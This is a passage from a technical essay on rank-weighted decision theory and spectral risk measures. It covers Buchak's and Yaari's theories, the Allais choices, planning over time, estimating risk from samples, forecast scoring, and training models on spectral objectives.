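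The spectrum 2p violates this axiom. A certain loss of 5 scores 5, and an even chance of losing 8 or nothing scores 0.75 × 8 = 6, so the certain loss is better. Mixing each with an even chance of no loss reverses the preference. Losing 5 with probability 1/2 scores 0.75 × 5 = 3.75, while losing 8 with probability 1/4 scores 0.4375 × 8 = 3.5. The added cases without a loss push the 5 into the upper half of the ranking, which raises its weight from 1 to 1.5 times its probability. The weight of the 8 rises only from 1.5 to 1.75 times its probability.

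Yaari's replacement for the axiom mixes payments instead of probabilities. According to Guriev, the dual theory keeps the other four axioms of expected utility. The Experimental Economics Center (2006) states the new axiom in terms of inverse distribution functions, which means averaging the quantiles of two losses at each level. The spectral risk of this average is the average of the two spectral risks. Averaging each option with the same N therefore gives risks of 2.5 + ρ(N)/2 and 3 + ρ(N)/2, so the order stays the same.

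Wächter and Mazzoni state the new axiom for averages of any random losses, which is too strong. Suppose N loses 8 when the gamble loses nothing, and nothing when the gamble loses 8. Averaging the gamble with N gives a certain loss of 4. Averaging the certain loss of 5 with N gives a loss of either 2.5 or 6.5, which scores 5.5. The order of the two options has reversed because N hedges the gamble. The axiom holds for spectral measures if N is comonotone with both options, so that it cannot hedge either.

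Buchak restricts the original theory in a similar way. Consider someone with these attitudes to amounts won on the toss of a fair coin:

| First option (heads, tails) | Second option (heads, tails) | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 150 | 0, 170 | Indifferent |
| 110, 150 | 100, 170 | Indifferent |
| 10, 50 | 0, 70 | Indifferent |
| 110, 50 | 100, 70 | Prefers the second |

In every row, the first option pays 10 more on heads and 20 less on tails. An expected utility theorist infers from the first two rows that going from 0 to 10 matters as much as going from 100 to 110. Given the third row, the person should then be indifferent in the fourth. But someone with linear utility and r(1/2) = 1/3 has all four attitudes. They weight the worse side of the coin by 2/3 and the better side by 1/3. Heads is the worse side in the first three rows, so an extra 10 on heads makes up for 20 less on tails.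 In the fourth row heads is the better side, so the first option scores 70 and the second scores 80.

Buchak compares this to taking $20 from the best-off person in a group to give $10 to the worst-off, which someone might accept without accepting the reverse. Her axiom requires consistent tradeoffs only between gambles that rank the states in the same order. A further axiom ensures that the person's beliefs do not depend on the stakes, so Bob does not think tails becomes more likely when he bets on heads. This matters for the charge of irrationality because letting the stakes change his beliefs would be wishful or fearful thinking, but the weight he puts on the worst case is not a belief.

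### Linear money and all-or-nothing investment

Keeping money linear has odd consequences. With φ(p) = 2p, an even chance of $20 is worth $5, so Bob prefers it to a certain $4. Multiplying the amounts by a million multiplies both scores by a million, so he must also prefer an even chance of $20 million to a certain $4 million. Most people would surely take the $4 million, for the same kind of reason as Alice.

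As a second example, suppose Bob can split his money between a safe asset that returns 2% and a risky asset that returns either 20% or −10%, with equal probability. The risky asset has an expected return of 5%, but under φ(p) = 2p it is worth −10 + 0.25 × 30 = −2.5%. If Bob invests a share s in it, his portfolio is worth −2.5s + 2(1 − s). This is linear in s, so the best share is either 0% or 100%, and here it is 0%. If the good return rises above 38%, the risky asset is worth more than 2% and the best share jumps to 100%. Someone with a smooth, concave utility function would instead put at least some money into any asset with an expected return above 2%, and would usually keep some in the safe one.

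The result depends on having only one risky asset. Hadar and Seo's *Asset diversification in Yaari's dual theory* (1995) shows that with two or more risky assets, conditions that lead expected-utility maximisers to diversify also lead Yaari's agents to do so. Suppose two independent assets are each equally likely to return 40% or −10%. Each alone is worth 2.5%, but half of each returns −10%, 15% or 40% with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which is worth about 5.6%. The gain comes from subadditivity, since one risky asset's good result can offset the other's bad one, whereas a safe asset's return is fixed.

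Quiggin's and Buchak's theories avoid both problems by adding a concave utility function. An investor who follows them may hold some of each asset, but still puts nothing into an asset whose rank-weighted return is below the safe return, however high its expected return.

### The Allais choices

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known objection to the independence axiom. It consists of two choices. The prizes are in millions of dollars, and the scores use linear utility and the risk function r(p) = p³.

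| Choice | Option | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 for certain | 1 |
| First | 89% chance of 1, 10% chance of 5, 1% chance of nothing | 0.974 |
| Second | 10% chance of 5, otherwise nothing | 0.005 |
| Second | 11% chance of 1, otherwise nothing | 0.0013 |

Most people choose the certain million in the first case and the 10% chance of five million in the second, which are the options with the higher scores. The mixed gamble's score is 0.99³ × 1 + 0.1³ × 4. r rises by 0.0297 when the probability of winning goes from 99% to 100%, but by only 0.0003 when it goes from 10% to 11%.

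No utility function can produce both choices. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice requires u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.1u(5), or 0.11u(1) > 0.1u(5). The second requires 0.1u(5) > 0.11u(1). The two choices differ only in the other 89% of cases, which pay a million in the first and nothing in the second. Under the independence axiom, those cases should not matter.

Yaari's theory fits this pattern only for someone very cautious. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, the mixed gamble scores 1.02, which beats the certain million's score of 1. If r is a power of p, the exponent must be between about 2.25 and 16.9 to produce the pattern. Someone with an exponent of 3 would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $699. Buchak's theory can fit the pattern with less extreme weighting because it combines the two sources of caution. If five million is only twice as good as one million, p²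 gives the mixed gamble 0.990, which is below the certain million's 1, and gives the options in the second choice 0.020 and 0.012.

A review of *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak's 2013 book, lists three ways to respond to the Allais paradox: give up expected utility theory, call the common choices irrational, or describe the outcomes differently. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, observes that the theory's mismatch with actual choices may be irrelevant from a normative perspective. That seems right, since many people also make mistakes in arithmetic. The choices count against the theory only if there is a good reason for them. The usual reason is that a person can give up a guaranteed million in the first choice but has no guarantee to give up in the second.

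An expected utility theorist can try to include this reason in the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million might be worse than just winning nothing, because of the regret. If the regretted outcome has a low enough utility, the common choices maximise expected utility. But Bob need not feel any regret. And if outcomes can include any feature of the gamble, every set of preferences maximises some expected utility, so the theory would not rule out any of them.

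Richard Pettigrew found a systematic way of redescribing the outcomes. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, accepts that it is consistent, and then shows what it does to the utilities. Take a gamble with utilities of 3, 5 and 6 and the risk function p²:

| Utility | Probability | Weight ÷ probability | Redescribed utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
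| 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The expected value of the last column is 4.14, equal to the gamble's risk-weighted expected utility. But the best outcome now has the lowest utility. Subtracting 3 from the original utilities changes no preference, yet it turns the last column into 0, 2.2 and 1.2, which gives the worst outcome the lowest utility instead. Pettigrew's utilities therefore reflect both how much the person wants each outcome and the rank weights, so people can still disagree about whether such weights are rational.

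Pettigrew also argues that an option's expected utility is a better estimate of its actual utility than a rank-weighted score is. Suppose one bet pays 100 on heads and another pays 100 on tails. Each bet is worth 50 by expected utility and 25 under p² weighting. However the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other pays 0, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first pair of estimates and 6,250 for the second. The result depends on squaring, since the absolute errors add up to 100 for both pairs. There is a reason to use squared error here, which is that the mean minimises its expected value. But the argument applies only if a score is meant to be an estimate, and an insurer that holds a reserve of 6.40 against option A is not predicting a loss of 6.40.

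### Changing plans after a coin toss

Some critics of rank weighting argue that it leads to a sure loss. However, someone with a rising spectrum will not accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss if the bets are offered all at once. If each bet is acceptable by itself, each has a spectral risk of at most zero. By subadditivity, their combined risk is also at most zero, whereas a sure loss has a positive risk. The person may still miss a sure gain by considering bets one at a time. With φ(p) = 2p, a ticket that pays 100 if a coin lands heads is worth 25, and so is one that pays 100 if it lands tails. At a price of 40 each, the person will refuse both, although together they cost 80 and always pay 100. The person can avoid this by considering the tickets together.

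The harder cases involve choices at different times. Suppose a coin lands heads, with no loss, or tails. After tails, the person chooses between a certain loss of 5 and a fair gamble on losing 8 or nothing. These are the options that violated the independence axiom, with the mixing now done by an actual coin:

| When the person compares them | Certain loss of 5 | Gamble on losing 8 |
|---|---|---|
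| Before the toss | 3.75 | 3.5 |
| After tails | 5 | 6 |

Before the toss, someone with φ(p) = 2p plans to gamble. After tails, the same person prefers the certain loss and abandons the plan. Nothing unexpected has happened, since the plan mattered only if the coin landed tails.

A trader could profit from this. Suppose the person starts with an arrangement that costs nothing on heads and 5 on tails. Before the toss, the person pays 0.2 to exchange it for the gamble, because 3.7, which includes the payment, is less than 3.75. After tails, the person pays 0.9 to change back, because 5.9, again including the payment, is less than 6. The person has then lost 0.2 on heads or 6.1 on tails, instead of 0 or 5, and is worse off however the coin lands.

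Free information can also be harmful. If the person has to choose before the toss, they take the gamble, which has a score of 3.5. If they can see the result first, they will choose the certain loss after tails, which raises the score calculated before the toss to 3.75. They should therefore pay up to 0.25 not to see the coin. Someone who minimises an expected disutility never has a reason to avoid free information, because at worst it leaves their choice unchanged.

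One reply is *sophisticated choice*, which means predicting one's own later choices and planning around them. A sophisticated person knows they would reverse the exchange after tails, so they refuse to pay 0.2 for it. But they would still pay up to 0.25 to be bound to the gamble, and would then end up worse off in every case than if they had gambled without paying. Ray Briggs argues that sophisticated choice therefore fails to show that such people are rational over time, but Buchak disagrees. A sophisticated person can correctly say that gambling without paying was never a real option, because they would have changed their mind, but only their own preferences ruled it out.

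*Resolute choice* is another, in which a person picks the best plan at the start and carries it out. In this example, a resolute person gambles after tails, cannot be exploited and has no reason to avoid seeing the coin. Thoma (2019) reports in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that several critics of expected utility theory have defended this approach. Others doubt that it is rational, because it can require people to act against the preferences they have at the time.

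A third reply is that the preferences should not change. If risk is a property of the whole gamble, the chance of heads still matters after the coin has landed tails. Before the toss, the tails cases occupied the levels from 0.5 to 1, where φ rises from 1 to 2. Rescaled to a total of one, these weights rise from 2/3 to 4/3 over the remaining cases, whereas starting afresh with φ(p) = 2p would give weights from 0 to 2. With the rescaled weights, the gamble scores 4.67 after tails, which is still better than losing 5.

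This makes the choice after tails depend on the loss that heads would have brought. If heads had meant a loss of 20, the tails cases would have occupied the lower half of the levels. The plan to gamble would then have scored 16.5, and the plan to lose 5 would have scored 16.25. Two people in the same position after tails, with the same attitude to risk, should therefore choose differently because of losses that neither of them suffered. Someone who thinks of a life as one large gamble may accept this, but anyone who thinks that only the remaining possibilities matter will find it a decisive objection.

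Briggs also points out a practical drawback. People usually simplify a complicated decision by replacing each later part with a single value. With φ(p) = 2p, the gamble after tails is as bad as a certain loss of 6. But replacing it with that loss gives a 1/2 probability of losing 6, which scores 4.5, while the plan to gamble scores 3.5 when assessed as a whole. Someone who always works backwards with such values makes consistent choices, but no longer judges total losses by their probabilities alone. They score a 25% chance of losing 8 at 3.5 if one draw decides it and at 4.5 if two coin tosses do.

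The problem affects nearly all coherent measures. Shapiro and Li report that among law-invariant coherent measures, only the expected loss and the largest possible loss can be computed stage by stage with measures of the same kind. They also prove that if no alternative beats a plan in every case, then under mild conditions one can construct measures for the later stages that keep that plan optimal. Since these measures are built around the plan, they give no independent reason for carrying it out. The alternative is to use static risk, which applies the measure once to the total outcome of the sequence, and to stick resolutely to the plan chosen at the start.

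### Many gambles

Being resolute creates a different difficulty, which begins with a story told by the economist Paul Samuelson. A colleague refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. If he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach, expected utility theory does not allow this combination. Buchak's theory does. With p² and linear utility, one bet is worth −$25, two are worth −$12.50 and three are worth about $9. A hundred are worth about $4,155, compared with an expected gain of $5,000. (Thoma gives $4,004.56. The difference of about 150 is half the $300 gap between neighbouring outcomes, which suggests a normal approximation without the usual half-step correction.)

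The value per bet approaches the expected gain as the number of bets grows. By the covariance identity, a spectral measure differs from the mean by at most the standard deviation of φ(U) times the standard deviation of the total. For n independent bets, the total has a standard deviation of 150√n, so the difference per bet is at most 150/√n times the standard deviation of φ(U). With φ(p) = 2p, this bound is 8.7 for a hundred bets, close to the actual difference of 8.5. Even someone who uses CVaR at 95% should accept the bets once there are more than 171 of them.

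Thoma turns this apparent success into an objection. People choose every day between a safe option and a risky one that is slightly better on average, such as a reliable lunch place and one that varies. A resolute person should evaluate all these choices together, because the later ones affect the value of the earlier ones, and would then make nearly the same decisions as someone maximizing expected utility. The theory was supposed to justify ordinary caution about small risks, but it does so only if people consider each risk separately. If they may do that whenever they like, the theory's recommendations depend on how they divide up their choices, and the risk function no longer describes a stable attitude.

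Sophisticated choice does not clearly avoid this. If the colleague knew that he would face exactly a hundred bets, one a day, he would reason backward from the last bet and refuse every one. He would gain nothing, although at the start he would have paid up to $4,155 to be forced to accept them all. This backward reasoning cannot start without a known last bet, and Thoma argues that a sophisticated person who expects enough further bets should accept them too in that case.

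Even a single bet can be worth taking if the colleague's other income is uncertain. Suppose that income is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10,000 and is independent of the bet. Adding the bet then raises the value of his total position by about $49, although the bet alone is worth −$25 to him. A small independent risk hardly changes the ranking of his good and bad years, so its outcomes receive nearly equal weights.

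Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg used the same point against Buchak's treatment of the Allais choices, and Buchak (2017) answers their critique in *Replies to Commentators*. Even someone who is certain to receive a million may have a life that goes well or badly. Suppose every outcome has a normally distributed uncertainty with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale where a million is worth 1 and five million is worth 2. With r(p) = p², the certain million falls from 1 to 0.887 and the mixed gamble from 0.990 to 0.900, so the gamble is now better and the usual pattern disappears. The uncertainty might shrink with wealth, since money also protects people from misfortune, but with standard deviations of 0.4 for nothing, 0.2 for one million and 0.1 for five million, the two scores are equal to three decimal places. If the standard deviation is 0.1 throughout, raising the exponent from 2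 to 2.05 restores the pattern, but a standard deviation that small makes it almost impossible for life to go worse than expected by the value of a million dollars.

These results depend on the risks being independent, or small compared with the rest of a person's life. If a single coin flip decided all hundred of the colleague's bets, he would win $20,000 or lose $10,000. With φ(p) = 2p, this gamble is worth −$2,500, a hundred times the value of one bet, so refusing all hundred would be as reasonable as refusing one.

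## Estimating a spectral risk from a sample

Computing the scores in the earlier sections requires knowing the distribution of the loss, but a bank or an engineer usually has only a sample, such as the losses on 250 trading days. The standard method treats the sample as the whole distribution. It sorts the n losses and applies the discrete weights σ₁ to σₙ. Statisticians call the result the plug-in estimate.

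### Why the plug-in estimate converges

Let Fₙ and qₙ be the distribution and quantile functions of the sample. The estimate differs from the true risk by the integral of φ(p)[qₙ(p) − q(p)]. Since φ never exceeds φ(1), the error is at most φ(1) times the area between the graphs of qₙ and q. That area equals the area between the graphs of Fₙ and F, because swapping the axes does not change areas. If the loss has a finite mean, the area shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so the estimate converges to the true risk when the spectrum is bounded.

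Mehta and colleagues turn this argument into an error bound. At each x, Fₙ(x) is the share of the sample at or below x, so it has a standard error of √(F(x)(1 − F(x))/n). Adding these errors over all x shows that the root-mean-square error of the estimate is at most

φ(1)/√n · ∫ √(F(x)(1 − F(x))) dx.

For 100 draws from option A and φ(p) = 2p, this limit is 1.16, and the actual error is about 0.76.

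The integral is infinite if the probability of exceeding x falls only as fast as 1/x². Mehta and colleagues therefore assume that E|L|^m is finite for some m above 2, and obtain

E[(estimate − ρ(L))²] ≤ 4 φ(1)² (m/(m − 2))² (E|L|^m)^(2/m) / n.

The bound grows with the square of the largest weight and shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Earlier results required bounded losses, a smooth spectrum, or one that gives the largest losses zero weight. Those conditions exclude common cases, since CVaR's spectrum has a jump and a model's squared error has no upper limit. The storm losses from the catastrophe-bond study have a tail that falls as x^(−3.44), so they satisfy the moment condition. But the bound is uninformative for Wang's spectrum and the proportional hazard spectrum, because their weights have no maximum.

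The plug-in estimate is also slightly too low on average. With φ(p) = 2p, the estimate is the average of the larger observation in each of the n² ordered pairs. But n of those pairs match an observation with itself, so on average they contribute the plain mean instead of the expected worse of two draws. For option A, the average estimate is therefore 6.40 − 2.4/n, or 6.16 with ten draws. Other spectra have the same downward bias, which also affects models trained on small batches. The bias arises because CVaR is a minimum over reserves, and the reserve with the lowest cost on the sample costs at least as much, on average, on the true distribution.

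### The price of weighting the tail

CVaR at 99% uses about one observation in a hundred. In a sample of 1,000 it is the average of ten losses, and in a sample of 250 it is the average of two and a half. The table shows what this does to the error:

| CVaR level | Losses used out of 1,000 | φ(1)² | Variance relative to the mean's, normal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
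| 50% | 500 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 3.7 |
| 95% | 50 | 400 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 10 | 10,000 | 21 |

The last column comes from the minimisation formula for CVaR. In a large sample the estimate behaves like the average of c + (L − c)⁺/(1 − β) with c fixed at the true VaR, because a small error in c hardly changes a minimum. Its variance is therefore

[Var(L | L > c) + β(CVaR − c)²] / ((1 − β)n).

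For normal losses the bound is far too pessimistic. It requires about 22 million observations to guarantee an error of a tenth of a standard deviation in the 99% CVaR, whereas about 2,100 are enough. For rare losses, though, the square of the largest weight is the right factor. Suppose a loss of 1 occurs with probability 0.1%, and otherwise there is no loss. The 99% CVaR is 100 times the mean, and its estimate is 100 times the sample mean unless more than 1% of the sample suffered the loss, so its squared error is 10,000 times that of the sample mean. Both errors are the same percentage of the quantity being estimated. With 1,000 observations, the standard error is about as large as the risk itself, and more than a third of samples contain no loss.

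### Estimators that satisfy the coherence axioms

When a risk estimate sets a bank's capital requirement, the bank must hold the estimated amount. *Coherent estimation of risk measures* (Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the four coherence axioms to the estimator, as a function of the n recorded losses. It proves that an estimator satisfies the axioms exactly when it is the highest value over some set of weighted averages of the sample, with non-negative weights that sum to one. If the estimator also ignores the order of the observations and is additive for comonotone samples, it is a single weighted average of the sorted losses, with weights that never decrease as the losses get larger. Acerbi's theorem already covered estimators of this form, and the new theorem shows that no others have all these properties.

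This excludes the common practice of fitting a distribution and calculating the risk from the fitted curve. For example, a normal distribution fitted to two recorded losses of 0 gives a 99% CVaR of 0. If one of those losses had instead been a gain of 1, the fitted spread would be larger and the reported risk would rise to 1.38. Fitting only the tail does not help. For one pair of American share portfolios, a fitted heavy-tailed curve gave 97.5% CVaRs of 0.053 and 0.048, but 0.124 for the combined position, which is more than the sum of the two.

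Estimates of value-at-risk (VaR) can violate subadditivity even for jointly normal losses, where the true VaR is subadditive. The 99% VaR estimate from 250 days of data is the third-largest loss. Aichele and colleagues simulated pairs of normal losses with a correlation of 0.9 and found that the estimate for the pair exceeded the sum of the separate estimates in over 20% of samples. In daily returns from 2025, it did so for 22.4% of 4,950 pairs of portfolios. Coherent estimators cannot converge to VaR as the sample grows, because their limit must also be coherent, and VaR in general is not.

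Coherence still leaves the weights open. The authors compared three coherent estimators of the 97.5% CVaR with 250 observations, which leaves 6.25 observations in the tail. The errors are root-mean-square errors as a percentage of the true value, and the Student t distribution has five degrees of freedom:

| Estimator | Weight on the worst loss | Error, normal | Bias, normal | Error, Student t | Bias, Student t |
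|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.160 | 8.7% | −1.5% | 16.7% | −1.8% |
| Average of the worst six | 0.167 | 8.7% | −0.8% | 17.1% | −0.8% |
| Extra weight on the worst loss | 0.239 | 9.2% | +1.3% | 19.9% | +3.6% |

The third estimator is the least accurate, but a supervisor who fears underestimates more than overestimates might reasonably prefer it. All three were more accurate than the estimate of the 99% VaR, whose error was 10.8% for normal losses and 21.6% for Student t losses. So the Basel Committee's switch to expected shortfall at 97.5% did not make the capital figure noisier, at least under these distributions.

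### Estimating a portfolio

Investors often care more about finding the best portfolio than measuring its risk, and the choice of spectrum then affects precision differently. Zhou and Yuan study investors who fix a target return and minimise a spectral risk estimated from past returns. They assume that returns are normal apart from a random factor that scales all assets' movements together, which allows for heavy tails. Each portfolio's loss then equals its standard deviation times a shock, minus the target return. The shock has the same distribution for every portfolio, so every spectral measure that assigns it a positive risk favours the portfolio with the lowest standard deviation. With unlimited data, these measures would all lead to the same portfolio, so the investor can pick the spectrum that gives the least noisy estimate.

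The spectrum affects the sampling variance of the portfolio weights only through a single number. With normal returns and a target equal to the return of the lowest-variance portfolio, this number is β(1 − β)/f(z)² for CVaR at level β, where z is the standard normal quantile at β and f is the normal density. It equals 1.57 at 50%, 2.9 at 90% and 13.9 at 99%, compared with 1 for the ordinary method of minimising the sample variance. Under a mild condition on the scaling factor, no single CVaR level strictly inside the permitted range is the most efficient choice. A suitable mixture of CVaRs can come arbitrarily close to the efficiency of the ordinary method when returns are normal, and can beat it when tails are heavy.

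The best mixture depends on the unknown scaling factor. Zhou and Yuan estimate that factor's distribution from the data, compute the best spectrum for it, and then use the same data to choose the portfolio. In large samples, this is as precise as knowing the best spectrum in advance. In simulations with five assets, 500 observations and heavy tails, the best spectrum reduced the mean squared error of the portfolio weights by 15–17% compared with minimising the variance, and the estimated spectrum did about as well. CVaR at 90% had roughly twice the error of minimising the variance. These results are a reason to choose the spectrum used for estimation separately from the one that describes the investor's attitude to risk. An investor may care about the worst 1% of cases and still estimate the portfolio better with a spectrum spread over the whole distribution. Outside this family of return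 distributions, however, changing the spectrum generally changes which portfolio is best.

### Sensitivity to a single observation

Suppose a clerk mistakenly adds 1,000 to the largest of 1,000 recorded losses. The mean rises by 1, the spectral risk with an exponential spectrum and k = 5 rises by about 5, and CVaR at 99% rises by 100. VaR at 99% does not change. Shapiro and Li's bound on rare, large losses implies that no coherent spectral measure limits the effect of such an outlier. VaR changes little as long as the probability of outliers is below one minus the VaR level.

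Cont, Deguest and Scandolo showed in 2010 that subadditivity conflicts with robustness. Under the classical statistical definition they used, an estimator is robust if a small change in the distribution of the data makes only a small change in the distribution of the estimate. Two distributions count as close if they differ only by a small amount of probability, even if that probability has moved a long way. A weighted average of sorted losses can be robust in this sense only if it gives no weight to the levels nearest 0 and 1. But the spectrum of a spectral measure never falls, so if it is zero near p = 1, it is zero everywhere and cannot have a total weight of one. Therefore no spectral measure, including the plain mean, is robust in this sense.

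Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle replied that the classical definition of robustness is unsuitable for risk measurement, because distributions can count as close under it even when their tails are very different. They replaced the yes-or-no test with an index that depends on how heavy a tail can be before the measure becomes infinite. A bounded spectrum has an index of 1, the same as the mean, and the proportional hazard spectrum has an index of r. The convergence argument above gives another way to measure robustness. If the area between two distribution functions is d, their spectral risks differ by at most φ(1)·d. Moving a probability of 0.0001 by a distance of 1,000 can therefore change the mean by up to 0.1, the exponential measure with k = 5 by up to about 0.5, and CVaR at 99% by up to 10.

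Whether the sensitivity is a fault depends on why the extreme value is there. A typing error should not affect the estimate, but ignoring the only flood in the record would defeat the purpose of the measure. Shapiro and Li acknowledge that some authors count the sensitivity of CVaR as an advantage. The sorted losses alone do not show why a value is extreme, so it seems better to check the largest observations individually than to adopt a measure that discards them all.

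### Guarantees without a model of the distribution

Conformal methods give guarantees for finite samples without assuming a particular distribution. They calibrate on past cases and assume only that the next case is exchangeable with them, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* extends these methods to spectral risk measures for a vehicle that must avoid obstacles whose positions it can only predict.

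The loss is the distance between an obstacle's predicted and observed positions, minus a safety buffer λ. Each calibration loss Lᵢ gets the weight wᵢ = φ(F(Lᵢ)). The method chooses the smallest buffer for which

(Σ wᵢLᵢ + φ(1)·B) / (Σ wᵢ + φ(1)) ≤ θ,

where θ is the permitted risk and B is the largest possible loss. The extra terms treat the next case as if it had the largest possible loss and the largest weight. In the simulations, with CVaR at 90%, 1,000 calibration cases and B = 5 metres, these terms add only about 5 centimetres to the buffer. With 50 cases they would add about a metre. For an unbounded spectrum such as Wang's, the method caps the weights near p = 1 and lowers θ to compensate.

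In 1,000 simulations with a moving obstacle, the prediction model was off by half a metre in each direction. The comparison method estimated CVaR from 100 samples of that model's predictions.

| | Comparison method | Conformal method |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the risk limit | 52.9% | 6.0% |
| Runs that avoided the obstacle | 67.5% | 100% |
| Average computing time per decision | 104.9 ms | 49.9 ms |

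Much of this gain must come from the calibration data, which gave only one of the two methods information about the half-metre error. The remaining 6% do not contradict the guarantee, which holds on average over all obstacle paths, not for each one. A more serious gap is that the weights require the true distribution function F. The paper estimates F from 100 separate cases and shows only by simulation that the risk stays below the limit.

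### Ranking rival forecasts

When two banks publish different forecasts of the same risk, a supervisor can use a scoring rule to compare them for some quantities. The rule scores each forecast against the loss that follows, and over time the forecaster who reports the true value gets the lowest average score. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if it has such a rule. Squared error works for the mean, and the score c + (L − c)⁺/(1 − β) works for VaR, where c is the forecast and L is the loss.

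Johanna Ziegel proved that the expected loss is the only spectral measure that is elicitable by itself. The measure with φ(p) = 2p shows why others fail. It assigns a risk of 6 both to a sure loss of 6 and to an even chance of losing 8 or nothing. If a scoring rule elicited this measure, a forecast of 6 would have the lowest expected score for each loss. It would also have the lowest expected score if a coin toss decided which loss applied, because the expected score would be the average of the two. But the combined loss is 0, 6 or 8 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and its risk is 6.5. The measure also violates the independence axiom, because mixing two losses of equal risk changes the risk.

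Some coherent measures outside the spectral family are elicitable. Aichele and colleagues discuss expectiles. An expectile is the number at which the average excess of losses above it balances the average shortfall below it, after weighting. If excesses count three times as much as shortfalls, the expectile of option A is 6.86. Splitting A into the part up to 3 and the excess over 3 gives two losses whose expectiles add up to 7.05, so expectiles are not additive for comonotone losses.

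Tobias Fissler and Ziegel showed that CVaR is elicitable together with VaR. The minimisation formula makes this possible, because VaR is the best reserve and CVaR is its cost. Suppose a forecaster reports v for VaR and a positive number e for CVaR. One valid score, when CVaR is positive, is

ln e + [v + (L − v)⁺/(1 − β)]/e.

Whatever e is, the expected score is lowest when v is the VaR, and the expectation of the bracket is then the CVaR. The function ln e + CVaR/e is in turn lowest at e = CVaR. For option A at β = 0.5, the true values are 2 and 7.2, and the expected scores of four forecasts are:

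| Forecast of VaR | Forecast of CVaR | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 2.974 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 3.002 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.049 |
| 0 | 7.2 | 3.085 |

The same construction works for a finite mixture of CVaRs, with one quantile forecast for each level. A smooth spectrum such as the exponential would need a forecast of every quantile, and therefore of the whole distribution.

The forecaster in the last row of the table has the CVaR exactly right but a poor forecast of VaR, so the joint score ranks that forecaster below one who puts the CVaR at 5. A supervisor who cares only about CVaR cannot avoid this by choosing a different score.

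A supervisor can still check whether a single bank's CVaR forecasts are high enough. Aichele and colleagues use a test that needs no scoring rule. They subtract the forecast from each day's loss, sort the results from worst to best, and count how many days they can add up before the running total stops being positive. If the 97.5% forecasts are right, this should be about 2.5% of days. Over 500 trading days in 2024 and 2025, it was 4.8%, 4.6% and 4.3% for the three coherent estimators, so their forecasts were too low. In simulations with independent days, the figures were only about 3%, so most of the shortfall probably came from treating the previous 250 days as independent draws from the next day's distribution.

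## Training a predictive model to minimise a spectral risk

A bank that estimates its risk from past losses cannot change those losses, but training can change the losses of a predictive model by adjusting its parameters. Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on training example i when the model has parameters θ. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises the average of the n losses, while spectral training minimises their rank-weighted sum:

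σ₁ℓ₍₁₎(θ) + σ₂ℓ₍₂₎(θ) + … + σₙℓ₍ₙ₎(θ),

where ℓ₍₁₎(θ) is the smallest loss, ℓ₍ₙ₎(θ) is the largest, and the weights come from the spectrum as before. Most methods add a penalty on large parameters.

### One gradient step

Gradient descent repeatedly moves θ a short distance in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. For the spectral objective, Mehta and colleagues compute all the losses, sort them, multiply each by the weight of its rank, and differentiate the sum. They can treat the weights as constants because a small enough change in θ doesn't reorder the losses unless two are tied. The gradient is therefore the sum of the individual losses' gradients, with the same weights.

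Take a model that predicts the same number θ for every example, with squared loss and targets of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14. ERM predicts the mean, 4. Starting from there, a step with φ(p) = 2p looks like this:

| Target | Loss at θ = 4 | Weight | Slope of the loss | Weight × slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.20 | 6 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 16 | 0.28 | 8 | 2.24 |
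| 14 | 100 | 0.36 | −20 | −7.20 |
| Total | | 1 | | −3.20 |

With equal weights the slopes would cancel. Here the weighted slopes add up to a negative number, so θ should rise, and a step size of 0.1 takes it to 4.32. Further steps lead to 5.6, where the weighted slopes cancel. At that point the largest loss has fallen from 100 to 70.56, and the average loss has risen from 26 to 28.56.

When losses are tied, the objective can have a kink, and the gradient depends on how the tied examples are ordered. Any order gives a valid *subgradient*, a generalised slope that optimisation methods can use in place of the gradient. Le (2026), in *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives*, proves this without assuming that the losses are convex. The paper also shows that, with enough data, the points where training can settle are close to those of the true spectral risk.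 The theorem requires a bounded spectrum and a model that varies smoothly with its parameters, so it does not cover Wang's spectrum or neural networks built from the common ReLU unit, which has a kink.

### Why the weights must not fall

If every ℓᵢ is convex, so is their average, and any local minimum that training finds is a global one. The spectral objective is also convex when its weights are non-decreasing. By the rearrangement inequality, the sorted sum is then the largest of all the sums that assign the weights σ₁ to σₙ to the examples. Each of these sums is convex, and the maximum of convex functions is convex.

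When the weights fall as the losses grow, the sorted sum is the smallest of those sums, and the smallest of several convex functions can have more than one local minimum. If the only targets are 0 and 14 and all the weight goes to the smaller loss, for example, the objective is the smaller of θ² and (θ − 14)². It is zero at both targets and rises to 49 halfway between them. Gradient descent ends up at whichever target is closer to its starting point.

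### Small batches

Sorting requires the loss on every training example. In ERM, people avoid computing every loss at each step by using a small random batch, whose average gradient equals the full gradient in expectation. Sorting a batch and applying the spectrum to the ranks within it generally minimises a different objective from the spectral risk over the full training set. For example, a batch of one has only one rank, which gets a weight of 1 under every spectrum, so the method is plain ERM.

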